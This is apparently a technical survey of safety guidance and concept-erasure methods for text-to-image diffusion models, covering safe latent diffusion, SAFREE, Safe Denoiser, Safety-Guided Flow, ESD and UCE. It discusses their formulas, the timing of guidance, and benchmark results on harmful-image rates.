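| No safety guidance | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Only the matching category | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| Only hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

For sexual prompts, steering away from the full list removed less than a third of the harmful images, while steering away from only the matching category removed nearly all of them. Steering away from hate alone gave slightly worse results on these prompts than using no guidance. Violent prompts showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

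Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the categories pushing the latent in different, sometimes partly opposite, directions. A combined push therefore keeps only some of what each category would contribute, and the relations between the categories change from step to step. This is probably only part of the explanation. Safe latent diffusion feeds the whole list to the text encoder as one text instead of adding up separate pushes, so the wording matters too. In the supplement to *When Safety Collides*, replacing the words on the full list with synonyms lowered the share of harmful images on a broader benchmark from 25.2% to 14.8%.

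The weakening appears to be robust. It also occurred with lists of 7 and 42 terms, and on Stable Diffusion 3, where 7.8% of images from the sexual prompts were still harmful with the matching category and 18.2% with the full list.

The proposed remedy, conflict-aware adaptive safety guidance, makes a separate prediction for each category at every step. It finds the category whose direction is closest to the prompt's and pushes away from that one alone. On the broader benchmark, this reduced the share of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8% with the default words. The benefit varied widely by category. On I2P, harmful sexual images fell by 61% relative to ordinary safe latent diffusion, but harassment images by only 1%. With seven categories, the method needs nine noise predictions per step instead of three.

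### Other ways to choose the direction

*SAFREE* (2024) edits the prompt's numerical encoding. It defines a subspace containing every combination of the encodings of a set of unsafe words. It then finds the prompt words whose encodings lie close to this subspace and removes the part of each encoding that falls inside it. The model denoises with the altered encoding, and SAFREE also adjusts the model's attention during sampling. It reduced unsafe outputs by 48% on SDXL and 47% on Stable Diffusion 3, and it also works on two video models.

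Merging the categories into one list also weakens SAFREE. In the supplement to *When Safety Collides*, 32.6% of images from sexual prompts were harmful when SAFREE used only the matching category. With all seven categories, the share rose to 63.0%, close to the 67.2% with no safeguard.

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, offer a geometric reason. They encoded 210 unsafe phrases, 30 for each of the seven categories, and found that the phrases effectively occupied about 187 directions out of a possible 210. Nearly every phrase added a new direction, so a small subspace misses much of what is unsafe. A large subspace starts to affect harmless topics that resemble unsafe ones, such as medical emergencies, combat sports and historical conflicts. A simple classifier that recognised 94.5% of new unsafe phrases also flagged 27% of phrases on these similar topics, compared with 3.4% of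 other harmless phrases.

CALM pairs each unsafe phrase with a harmless counterpart. It selects the few categories relevant to the prompt and moves the encoding of the offending words just far enough towards their harmless counterparts. If no category is relevant, it changes nothing. It also applies a similar correction to the noise predictions, in case unsafe content emerges despite the change to the prompt's encoding.

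Words are not the only way to specify what to avoid. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, use a collection of unsafe images. Their method, Safe Denoiser, splits the average behind the clean estimate into a safe part and an unsafe part:

E_all = P_safe · E_safe + P_unsafe · E_unsafe

P_safe and P_unsafe are the probabilities that the current sample came from a safe or an unsafe image. Solving for the safe part gives

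E_safe = E_all + (P_unsafe / P_safe) · (E_all − E_unsafe)

The second term pushes the sample away from unsafe images, with a weight equal to the odds that the sample is unsafe. The weight is 0.25 when the probability is 20%, 1 at 50%, and 9 at 90%. If these quantities were known exactly, a sampler that followed this rule would produce only safe images and still cover the full range of them.

Computing the odds exactly would mean comparing the sample with billions of safe images, so Kim and colleagues approximate them with the sample's average closeness to the stored unsafe images, multiplied by a constant. They stored 515 images for nudity and 3,000 for the wider set of harms. The method estimates the unsafe part as a weighted average of these images, so it may miss unsafe content unlike them. In text-to-image models, the safe estimate replaces only the unprompted part of classifier-free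 guidance, so the prompt can still steer the sample toward unsafe content. Kim and colleagues therefore combine their method with SAFREE or safe latent diffusion, which deal with the prompt.

A third option is to let an image classifier supply the direction. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compute the clean estimate at a step and score its safety with a function g. For nudity, g is the negative of the total confidence with which a detector finds exposed body parts. The method then works out how a small change in the prompt's encoding c would change the score, and moves the encoding in the direction that raises it:

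c ← c + ρ · ∇_c g(x̂_0(x_t, c))

Here ρ sets the size of the change, and the model uses the new encoding to predict noise. Changing the latent directly would be simpler, but it can push the sample towards images that score well on the classifier and look unnatural. In a comparison on everyday captions, changing the latent raised FID from 23.22 to 26.90, while changing the encoding lowered it to 22.00.

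The method can also suppress an artist's style. GPT-4o, as the judge, recognised Van Gogh's style in all of the unguided pictures, 60% of those made with safe latent diffusion and 30% of those made with this method. Its recognition of other artists' styles fell only from 89% to 85%. The test used just 20 prompts per artist.

Because the clean estimate starts out blurred, a detector built for finished pictures may miss unsafe content until the layout has settled. The nudity tests are somewhat circular, because the same detector steered the samples and judged the results, although Na and colleagues also checked them with a second classifier. In full precision, the method raised memory use from 8 to 45 gigabytes, compared with 13.5 for safe latent diffusion. A batch of four pictures took 24 to 51 seconds, depending on the settings, compared with 23 for safe latent diffusion and 16 for unguided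 generation.

### How hard to push

In safe latent diffusion, the push is weakest where the prompted and unsafe predictions agree most, because below the cap it grows with the difference between them. If both were 0.15 in the earlier example, the scale would be zero, even though the prompt would be following the list of harms perfectly. Yu and Moon, as well as Kim and colleagues, point out that this rule is backwards. The effect may be small in practice, because at the medium setting the push reaches its cap once the difference reaches 0.001.

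Yu and Moon consider the cap itself a more serious problem because it limits the push for very unsafe prompts. They also found that the maximum setting spread the push over most of the picture, which could produce a different but equally unsafe image.

SP-Guard estimates the risk during the first 10 of 50 steps. At each step, it measures how closely the prompt's direction matches that of each unsafe concept, and it takes the highest average as the risk score. It then pushes only the 10% of latent elements that the unsafe concept affects most. With a risk score of 0.3, these elements get a scale between 1.2 and 2.4 at first, and between 0.3 and 0.6 in the later steps. On I2P, SP-Guard produced 11.2% unsafe images with an FID of 20.78. The strong setting of safe latent diffusion was about equally safe, at 11.6%, but its FID was 25.83. Pushing only the relevant parts seems to avoid most of the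 damage to quality.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, instead update the estimate of risk at every step. A fixed push distorts pictures in which the unwanted concept is absent, and may be too weak when a prompt strongly evokes it. Their measure of how far the concept is present rests on two distances:

‖ε_p − ε_∅‖² − ‖ε_p − ε_S‖²

The measure is high when the prompt changes the prediction a lot and brings it close to the unsafe one. For the single element in the earlier example, it is 0.04² − 0.01² = 0.0015. Reversing all the signs gives the same value, so the measure does not have the asymmetry of the threshold test in safe latent diffusion. Choi and colleagues combine the values from earlier steps with a forecast based on the clean estimate. The sampler changes nothing unless this total exceeds a limit. When it does, they calculate the smallest push that would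 bring the total back within the limit, and usually apply somewhat more.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) is an add-on for existing safety methods. These methods often use a single description of harm to decide what to avoid, whether the sample is currently unsafe, which correction to apply and how long to continue. SAFREE, for example, analyses the prompt once and keeps the result for the whole run. The add-on makes these decisions separately at each step. It chooses between a direct correction and a milder one that protects the harmless content of the prompt. It rules out any correction that would interfere too much with that content, then picks the remaining one that best matches the current unsafe signal. If neither is acceptable, it leaves the step to the underlying method.

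On CoPro, a set of prompts covering seven kinds of harm, the average probability of an inappropriate image was 0.223 without a safeguard. The addition lowered that probability from 0.170 to 0.131 for safe latent diffusion and from 0.153 to 0.088 for SAFREE, though the images matched the prompts slightly less well in both cases. It added 0.16 seconds to the 4.9 seconds SAFREE takes to generate an image.

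### When to push

These methods start steering at different points for different reasons. Safe latent diffusion delays steering so that the composition can form, then continues to the last step. SP-Guard delays steering to gather evidence about the prompt, and later sharply reduces the strength to avoid visible flaws in the picture. When Yu and Moon made this reduction gradual, the balance between safety and preserving the original picture stayed about the same.

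Safe Denoiser acts only at the beginning of sampling because, according to Kim and colleagues, the average of stored unsafe images disturbs fine detail near the end. The exact version of their formula does not favour the first step. Near pure noise, the sample contains almost no information, so the odds that it will become an unsafe image are about the overall share of unsafe images. If one image in a hundred is unsafe, the correct weight at the start is about 0.01, and it grows only if the sample moves towards unsafe content. The largest pushes would then come during or after the critical window for that content.

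*SafeGuide* argues that unsafe content emerges at different stages for different prompts, so it varies the timing of the push with the prompt. It uses reinforcement learning to train a separate network to set when the push peaks and how strong it is. The strength rises and falls in a bell shape.

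## Experiments that change the timing of safety guidance

Most developers of safety guidance have chosen its timing by rule of thumb. A few researchers have tested different timings and found conflicting results. One group, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps, got the fewest unsafe images by applying guidance only during the first 10 to 20 steps. Another group, using the same model and number of steps, recommended waiting until step 15 to start.

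### Safety-Guided Flow

The fullest argument for guiding at the very start comes from Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*. Two of them also worked on Safe Denoiser, and the new method likewise steers away from stored unsafe images. At each step it takes the clean estimate x and scores its similarity to every stored image y:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The score is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they get further apart, at a rate set by the width σ. The method then shifts the clean estimate in the direction that lowers its average similarity to the unsafe images fastest:

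push = λ · (2/σ²) · Z · (x − ȳ)

Here λ is the strength, Z is the average similarity, and ȳ is an average of the unsafe images that gives more weight to the similar ones. The sampler continues from the shifted estimate.

With a single stored image, the push is strongest at a distance of σ. It falls to about 5% of its peak strength at 3σ and about 16% at 0.1σ, so a clean estimate that has nearly reproduced an unsafe image gets only a weak push. The software resets σ at every step according to how far away the nearest stored images are, so the push does not fade just because a sample is unlike all of them. Switching it off requires a separate rule, and Kim and colleagues use a time limit.

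They prove that this push points in the same direction as Safe Denoiser's and differs only in strength. They also relate it to Shielded Diffusion, an earlier method that pushes only when the clean estimate comes within a fixed radius of a protected image. This match is looser because the two strengths agree at only one chosen distance.

For the main safety test, Kim and colleagues used 515 unsafe images and three collections of hostile prompts designed to produce nudity. They added each example-based method to SAFREE, which edits the prompt's encoding. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

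| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116 prompts) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |
| SAFREE and Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |

The new method did better than Safe Denoiser on all three prompt collections, although the gap on the smallest was six images. It added about 0.1 seconds to the 4.2 seconds that SAFREE takes per image. The prompts came from fixed lists that other researchers had built earlier, so none were written to attack this defence.

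### Why early pushes might count for more

Kim and colleagues support their choice of timing with a theorem from control theory, where engineers use similar results to keep robots away from obstacles. The theorem uses a function h(x) that is positive for safe samples, negative for unsafe ones and zero on the boundary between them. Time s runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished picture. The model's own drift and a safety push of strength β(s) together move the sample.

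The theorem makes two assumptions about samples close to the boundary, meaning those with |h| no larger than a margin δ:

- The push always raises h, by at least μ per unit of strength.
- The model's own drift changes h at a rate of at most L · |h|.

Under these assumptions, the sample reaches the safety margin δ by a deadline s_c if

e^(∫₀^s_c L ds) · h(x_0) + μ · ∫₀^s_c w(u) β(u) du ≥ δ

The weight w(u) is the exponential of the integral of L from time u to the deadline s_c. If L is constant, the weight is e^(L(s_c − u)). With L = 2 and a deadline of 0.5, a push at time 0 has a weight of 2.72 and a push at time 0.4 has a weight of 1.22, so the later push must be about 2.2 times as strong to contribute as much to the guarantee. Earlier pushes count more because, in the worst case, the drift carries an unsafe sample deeper into unsafe territory at a rate proportional to its depth, so a small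 early correction prevents a larger gap later.

Under the assumptions, any schedule that satisfies the inequality is safe, but a schedule that fails it may be safe too. Moving the pushes earlier raises the margin the theorem guarantees, but not necessarily the sample's actual margin. Kim and colleagues also sketch a converse, but it needs an upper limit on how much the push can raise h, and their assumption supplies only a lower limit. The claim on their conference poster, *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)*, that "Earlier guidance is provably better" goes further than their proof.

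The assumption about drift is also very strong. It implies that the drift cannot change h on the boundary, where h is zero, so the unguided model never moves a sample from one side to the other. The starting noise then determines whether a picture will be unsafe. The two-cluster example has this property when the sampler adds no fresh noise, and there too the earliest push worked best. But the sampler in the nudity tests adds fresh noise at every step, and with that kind of sampler, a push inside the critical window worked best in the two-cluster example.

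Kim and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a sample near the unsafe region must already be fairly free of noise, and that the drift is weak by then. If so, samples reach the region's boundary late in the run, and the theorem is of little use for understanding guidance applied at the start, when samples are still far from the boundary.

The proof also has a gap. The inequality it uses follows from the stated assumption only while the sample is on the unsafe side. On the safe side, the assumption allows the drift to pull the sample back towards the boundary, which reduces early gains. In that case, the weights in the example become 0.37 at time 0 and 0.82 at time 0.4, so the later push has more effect. A version of the theorem still holds if the drift carries samples away from the boundary on both sides, as in the two-cluster example.

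Kim and colleagues call the period before the deadline a critical window, but the user picks this deadline, whereas the windows in Li and Chen's theory are when the model settles a particular feature. The theorem also gives no reason to stop guidance at any particular point, since extra guidance before the deadline never lowers the guaranteed margin. Stopping afterwards is safe under the further assumption that the unguided model keeps safe samples safe from then on.

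### Three sweeps and a memorization test

The better evidence for early guidance is experimental. Kim and colleagues ran three sweeps on the hostile nudity prompts, again on top of SAFREE:

- **Equal strength.** Guidance began at the first step and covered the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 95% of denoising, always with λ = 0.03.
- **Equal total budget.** The windows were the same, but λ fell as they got longer, so that strength multiplied by length stayed constant.
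- **Shifted window.** A window covering about a fifth of the run moved from the beginning to the end, with λ = 0.03.

ASR was lowest when guidance covered the first 20% to 40% of denoising, and it rose as the guidance window grew longer or moved later. Safe Denoiser showed the same pattern in all but one case. The charts give no exact values, so only the direction of the effect is clear.

The shifted window is the most direct test of timing, because the strength and length of the guidance barely change. It gives good evidence that this kind of guidance works better in the first fifth of the run than in any later fifth. In the equal-budget sweep, spreading the same total guidance over more steps made it less effective.

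The rise in ASR at equal strength is harder to explain. Those runs applied the same early guidance as the short window and then continued it, so by the theorem's reasoning they should have been at least as safe. In some published examples, nudity disappeared with a short window and came back with a longer one. Kim and colleagues suggest that prolonged guidance makes denoising unstable and can leave samples stuck in unsafe regions. They saw something similar in a toy problem with eight clusters of points, one of them unsafe. Stopping the guidance halfway brought the samples closer to the intended distribution, with a squared distance of 0.937 compared with 1.009.

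Overly strong guidance may be part of the problem. The sweeps began at λ = 0.03, 20 times the strength used for the main results, and even the weakest equal-budget run was about four times as strong as the main results. A longer window might do no harm at the strength used for the main results.

SAFREE also remained active during the sweeps. The results therefore apply to the timing of example-based guidance in a model that already has a safeguard against unsafe prompts, and do not show that all safety guidance can end after a fifth of the run.

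In a separate test, the same researchers used the method to reduce copying of training images. They overtrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a small set of photographs until it reproduced them, then set those photographs as the images to avoid. The similarity column gives the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images, so it reflects the closest copies.

| Guidance covers | Similarity | FID |
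|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0.437 | 41.19 |
| First 20% | 0.338 | 32.44 |
| First 40% | 0.328 | 35.66 |
| First 60% | 0.334 | 36.97 |
| First 80% | 0.324 | 40.35 |
| First 95% | 0.317 | 43.07 |

The summary in the main paper gives a similarity of 0.328 and an FID of 32.44 for stopping guidance early, against 0.317 and 43.07 for guidance throughout. According to the detailed results, the two early-stopping figures come from different runs, and the run with an FID of 32.44 had a similarity of 0.338. Even with the corrected figure, guiding for the first fifth of generation achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in copying. It also improved FID, while guidance throughout made it slightly worse.

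Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used the method to make Stable Diffusion 3 produce more varied pictures. Stopping guidance after 22% of the run kept about 80% of the gain in variety. FID rose from 29.77 to 31.81, whereas guidance throughout raised it to 36.81. For copying and variety, guidance in the later steps still helped a little but greatly reduced image quality. Continuing guidance made the main result worse only in the nudity sweeps.

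### Evidence for a later start

A negative prompt used only in the first few steps can also create the object it names, as it did with the glasses. To find out why, Ban and colleagues ran five pairs of prompts with ten random seeds each, and compared the noise predictions for the ordinary prompt with and without the negative prompt. Adding the negative prompt increased the part of the ordinary prediction that pointed towards the unwanted object.

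A service that applies a brief early push to every request risks introducing nudity into images from harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues tested everyday prompts for image quality and prompt matching, but did not report how often their guidance introduced nudity. Their results therefore do not show whether pushing away from example images can cause the same problem.

Ban and colleagues also measured when a negative prompt is most influential. They compared the network's attention to a word in the negative prompt with its attention to the related word in the ordinary prompt, across ten prompt pairs and ten seeds. For nouns such as "glasses", the ratio peaked at step 5 of 30. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off around step 10, once there was an object for the adjective to describe. In one failed attempt to remove an object, attention did not reach the right corner of the picture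 until step 8, when the object had nearly formed.

In *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend starting even later. They train a single vector that moves a prompt's encoding away from a list of harms, and the sampler adds this vector to every prompt's encoding. Training takes about 15 minutes and involves only 845 numbers. On the I2P prompts, the vector reduced the share of unsafe images from 40% to 12%, compared with 19% for the medium setting of safe latent diffusion.

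Because the vector is the same at every step, the user can choose when to start adding it. Li and colleagues compared several starting points in a run of 50 steps and judged step 15 the best overall. Starting before step 10 changed the picture's content too much, while starting after step 25 had little or no effect. The timing mattered more for some prompts than for others.

They judged this from example pictures and do not report ASR for each starting step. They also note that earlier guidance influences the picture more. They therefore prefer step 15 because it keeps the user's composition, much like the warm-up in safe latent diffusion. An operator who cared only about blocking unsafe content might well start earlier with the same vector.

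In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer the internal activations of newer image generators such as FLUX.1 [dev]. In a case study, they found stronger safety effects at "later diffusion timesteps", the opposite of the early-guidance result. The case study seems to use a single prompt, for an old photograph of a zombie apocalypse.

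Xue and colleagues' result for later timesteps may not be about the timing of steering. They report that pictures often became safer at later timesteps even without steering, which makes little sense if "later" refers to when the steering happened. Most likely they varied the total number of steps, since their best configuration had "50 steps" and their other case studies used 20 to 30. They also say they did not isolate the effect of individual timesteps. The result is too unclear to count against early guidance.

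### A separate period for each concept

If each concept takes shape at its own pace, a single start and stop time may not suit them all. In *Towards Safe Concept Transfer of Multi-Modal Diffusion via Causal Representation Editing* (2024), Dong, Wang and colleagues developed a way to find the steps that matter for one concept. They worked with Kosmos-G, a generator that accepts pictures as well as text, so a user can show it a Van Gogh painting and ask for a dog in that style. Their safeguard removes the part of the network's attention output that points towards the protected style or object.

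Dong and colleagues define the causal period of a concept as the shortest stretch of steps in which this editing does the most good. Testing every combination of 50 steps would take about 10^15 trials, so they use a shortcut:

1. They edit at every step and record how confidently a classifier detects the concept in the finished picture.
2. They stop editing at the first step, then at the first two, and so on, until the classifier's confidence rises noticeably. That point marks the start of the period.
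3. They repeat the process from the last step backwards to find the end.

This takes at most about 100 trials. The shortcut only trims the two ends, so it cannot remove any unnecessary steps in the middle.

Dong and colleagues show four periods, apparently counted from the noisy end, which are steps 1 to 22 and 3 to 19 for two objects, and steps 1 to 21 and 4 to 28 for two styles. All four begin within the first 8% of the run and end between 38% and 56%. Limiting the editing to such periods nearly halved the extra computation. They also moved a 17-step window through the run, but show the outcome only as pictures for one prompt.

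The periods support early editing, but they are longer than the window that worked best for Safety-Guided Flow. They provide little evidence that styles need later treatment than objects. The period for one style ends latest, but the period for the other is almost the same as that for one of the objects. Four examples are too few to settle this, especially since Tinaz and colleagues found a clear difference between layout and style in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

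### When there are only a few steps

These studies all used at least 20 steps per run, and most used 30 or 50. Many recent generators need only one to four steps because developers have trained them to cover a large part of the process in a single step, so timing rules from longer runs do not easily apply to them.

A guidance window covering the first fifth of a run contains ten steps if the run has 50 steps, but only 0.8 of a step if it has four. If the software rounds the number of guided steps down, the four-step run gets no guidance. The published procedure for Safety-Guided Flow instead checks the noise level at which each step begins. A step that begins at pure noise counts as inside the window, so the method would guide the first of the four steps, which is a quarter of the run.

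That one push is a poor substitute for the ten in the longer run, where the method recalculates the push after each step as the clean estimate sharpens. With four steps, the method relies entirely on the first estimate, which is very blurred in a conventional model. A model trained for few steps may give a sharper first estimate, which could make early guidance more precise, but none of the timing studies tested such a model.

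Delayed guidance has a similar problem. Li and colleagues advise starting at step 15 of 50, which is 30% of the way through and falls inside the second step of a four-step run. A user must either guide the whole second step, starting earlier than advised, or wait for the third, which begins at the halfway point, where they found that guidance had almost stopped working. The choice in such a short run is therefore whether to guide the first step, the second or both.

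Negative prompts may not be available. Many few-step models have the effect of classifier-free guidance built into their weights and run without the separate unprompted prediction that a negative prompt would replace.

### Why the results differ

The clearest results look more alike when expressed as shares of the run.

| Study | What supplies the push | Best period | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
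| Kim and colleagues | Unsafe images | From the start to 20–40% | Low ASR |
| Ban and colleagues | Negative prompt | From 17% to 50% | Removing an object with little other change |
| Li and colleagues | Learned change to the prompt's encoding | From 30% onwards | Safe pictures with the same composition |
| Dong and colleagues | Example images, through attention | From 2–8% to 38–56% | Classifier no longer detects the concept |

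Part of the disagreement comes from coarse measurement. The best start for a negative prompt, at 17% of the run, falls inside the first window that Kim and colleagues tested. They moved that window in jumps of ten steps, so their sweeps don't compare starting at step 1 with starting at step 8. Coarse measurement doesn't explain the recommendation to wait until 30%, which is a real disagreement.

Different goals probably explain most of the disagreement about timing. Ban and colleagues wanted to remove one object from a picture and leave the rest alone, and Li and colleagues wanted to keep the composition. Both therefore preferred to delay guidance, although using a negative prompt throughout removes more objects. The difference in goals does not explain why longer guidance increased nudity in the sweeps, since stopping early improved both safety and quality there.

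The difference between broad and local content only partly explains when safety guidance works best. It suggests that guidance should start early for a whole scene and later for something like a pair of glasses. The difference between nouns and adjectives fits this idea. Nudity fits less well, because the earliest window worked best even though exposed body parts are often a small part of a picture and safe latent diffusion could still add clothing after 10 of 50 steps.

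The type of guidance may resolve this. Guidance that compares the image with whole unsafe images affects everything those images have in common, including pose and framing. It can prevent nudity by steering towards a different scene, such as a portrait cropped at the shoulders, and it should do so before the layout settles. In an example from Kim and colleagues that points the same way, they asked for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings and used four versions of Munch's *The Scream* as the images to avoid. Guidance in the first fifth of the run removed the resemblance and kept the portrait sharp, while longer guidance distorted the portrait.

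A negative prompt works only after the object's surroundings have formed. Text descriptions can also miss content that the user supplies as an image. In tests on Kosmos-G, safe latent diffusion reduced the average rate of protected styles only from 33% to 25%, while editing based on example images reduced it to 2%. Adding a phrase such as "without Van Gogh style" to the user's prompt raised the rate to 47%.

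Verbal guidance can still be useful early on, despite the distinction between words and images. Safe latent diffusion was safest at its maximum setting, which starts at the first step but also applies the strongest guidance. The glasses appeared when a negative prompt began early and stopped after only a tenth of the run. None of these researchers compared verbal and image guidance with the same prompts and windows, which would show how much the difference matters.

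The last explanation concerns when there is enough evidence that an image will be unsafe. The prompt alone can be enough, so safety guidance need not wait for evidence from the picture, even though the first clean estimate is uninformative. Without a safeguard, 80% to 96% of the images from the hostile prompts showed nudity, so the odds of an unsafe image are between about 4 to 1 and 25 to 1 from the outset. These odds set the weight in Safe Denoiser's exact formula.

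Most everyday prompts, unlike hostile ones, don't lead to unsafe pictures. If one picture in a hundred would be unsafe, a strong push at the first step alters 99 harmless pictures for every unsafe one it might prevent. Testing on hostile prompts therefore makes early guidance look better than it would on a service's ordinary traffic. A service could use the strong early push only when the prompt already looks risky, and otherwise wait until the clean estimate shows something unsafe.

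## Concept erasure by changing the model's weights

Anyone with the weights can switch off safety guidance, whereas concept erasure is built into the weights. Developers of concept erasure have to choose which denoising steps to train the model on, and they disagree about this roughly as much as developers of guidance disagree about when to apply it.

### Training a model to steer away

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains a model to predict what negative guidance would have produced. For the concept's prompt c, the target is

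ε_θ(x_t, c) ← ε_θ*(x_t, ∅) − η · [ε_θ*(x_t, c) − ε_θ*(x_t, ∅)]

Here θ* stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, θ for the copy in training, and η for the strength of the erasure. The bracket is the direction in which the concept's name moves the noise prediction, and the minus sign reverses it. Each training update has four parts:

1. The copy partly denoises a random sample, using the concept's prompt.
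2. The original model predicts the remaining noise twice, with and without the prompt.
3. The training program combines the two predictions into the target.
4. It adjusts the copy's weights to bring the copy's own prediction for the prompt closer to the target.

To erase a concept, Gandikota and colleagues updated the model's weights 1,000 times, using only the concept's name and no training images. They wanted a method that needed less compute than retraining on filtered data. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data had taken 150,000 GPU-hours, and the model still produced many unsafe images.

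Suppose that for one element of the latent the original model predicts 0.10 without a prompt and 0.15 with the concept's prompt. With η = 1, the target is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. The edited model gives 0.10 − 7.5 × 0.05 = −0.275 if training has left the unprompted prediction unchanged.

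The target comes from a formula for the distribution of images that the edited model should produce:

P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c | x)^η

An image should become rarer the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept. With η = 1, an image with a 0.9 probability of showing the concept becomes 90 times rarer relative to one with a probability of 0.01.

The result depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network. It removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him, and has little effect on other painters' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes the concept more broadly. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for removing nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude images don't mention nudity. When they used ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of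 other artists' styles.

*Obliviate* (2026) uses negative guidance as a training target for image generators that produce a picture token by token rather than by diffusion. A larger η generally strengthened the erasure, but the effect on image quality varied by model. Liquid's FID stayed close to its original value with η between 2 and 3, while EMU3-Gen's FID rose sharply.

Many other methods replace the unwanted concept with a substitute instead of steering away from it. Kim and Qi write the general form of these methods' training loss as the squared difference between the new model's prediction for the unwanted concept and the original model's prediction for the substitute, such as "artist" for "Van Gogh". The choice of substitute affects which steps to train.

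### Calculating new weights directly

Some edits need no training at all. In a cross-attention layer, one matrix turns the encoding c of each word into a key, which the layer uses to match words to image regions. Another turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes to those regions. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new versions of both matrices. Their method, UCE, looks for the matrix W that minimises

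Σ_erase ‖W·c_i − W_old·c_i*‖² + Σ_keep ‖W·c_j − W_old·c_j‖²

The first sum makes each erased concept c_i give the output that its substitute c_i* used to give. The substitute can be "art" for an artist's name, or the empty prompt for nudity. The second sum holds the outputs for a list of other concepts in place. Because the expression is a least-squares problem, it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_erase W_old·c_i*·c_iᵀ + Σ_keep W_old·c_j·c_jᵀ) · (Σ_erase c_i·c_iᵀ + Σ_keep c_j·c_jᵀ)⁻¹

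The inverse exists only if the listed encodings span the whole encoding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists. The calculation takes less than a minute.

The formula also shows why erasing one concept can damage another. If an artist to erase and an artist to keep had identical encodings, W would have to send one encoding to two different outputs, and the least-squares solution would be halfway between them. Real encodings only partly overlap, but the conflicts accumulate as more artists are erased. The UCE researchers erased some of 1,000 artists while preserving the rest. FID was 14.49 for the original model, 15.09 with 100 artists erased, and 72.40 with 500 erased, at which point the images no longer matched their prompts well.

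UCE redirects the encodings on its list, but other encodings may still make the model generate the concept. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces RECE, which calculates such an encoding for the edited model, erases it too, and repeats the process. An extra term limits the damage to unrelated concepts. All the calculations have exact solutions, and the whole edit takes about three seconds.

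According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any generator with this kind of cross-attention. MACE removes up to 100 concepts by training a small add-on for each and merging them. It depends on diffusion schedules and doesn't carry over to models that generate images token by token.

### Making the concept less likely

The bluntest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to increase the error in the noise prediction on images of the unwanted concept, whereas ordinary training reduces that error. The error has no upper limit, so the objective doesn't define a stopping point. Park and Park observe that methods of this kind often produce noisier, less attractive images and may still not erase the concept completely.

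A task vector reaches a similar result by a detour. The developer first trains a copy of the model to be better at producing the concept, then subtracts the change in the weights from the original:

θ_new = θ_original − α · (θ_concept − θ_original)

The constant α sets how far to move in the opposite direction.

Adversarially trained erasure prepares the model for attempts to bring the concept back. STEREO first searches for inputs that still produce the concept after an erasure, then fine-tunes the model to resist them in a way meant to preserve its other abilities. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstood a strong recovery attack that defeated other methods, but that it lowered image quality. SuMa is designed to reduce this loss by replacing the concept with a closely related one, such as turning a garbage truck into a semi-trailer truck.

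Searching for hostile inputs also takes a lot of computing time. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) shortens the search by using relations between words and images that the text encoder has learned. The method erases a concept in four minutes, though one attack still defeats it.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

A model that generates something else when prompted for a church may have lost the ability to generate churches, or it may only have stopped responding to the word. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first outcome destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. In removal, the prompt may still point towards churches, but the model has become unlikely to generate one and produces something similar instead. In avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt's influence,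 and the model's knowledge of churches may remain intact.

The two can't be distinguished using ordinary prompts. Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and used classifiers to check the generated images for the erased concept and for unrelated ones.

| Method | Erased concept still recognised | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
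| STEREO | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |

All seven methods look successful in the first column. To find out what had happened inside the models, Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of the edit and tracked what replaced the concept. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images tended to shift steadily towards one consistent alternative, as would happen if the prompt still guided the model to the place where the concept used to be. ESD produced varied images, closer to what the model makes without a prompt.

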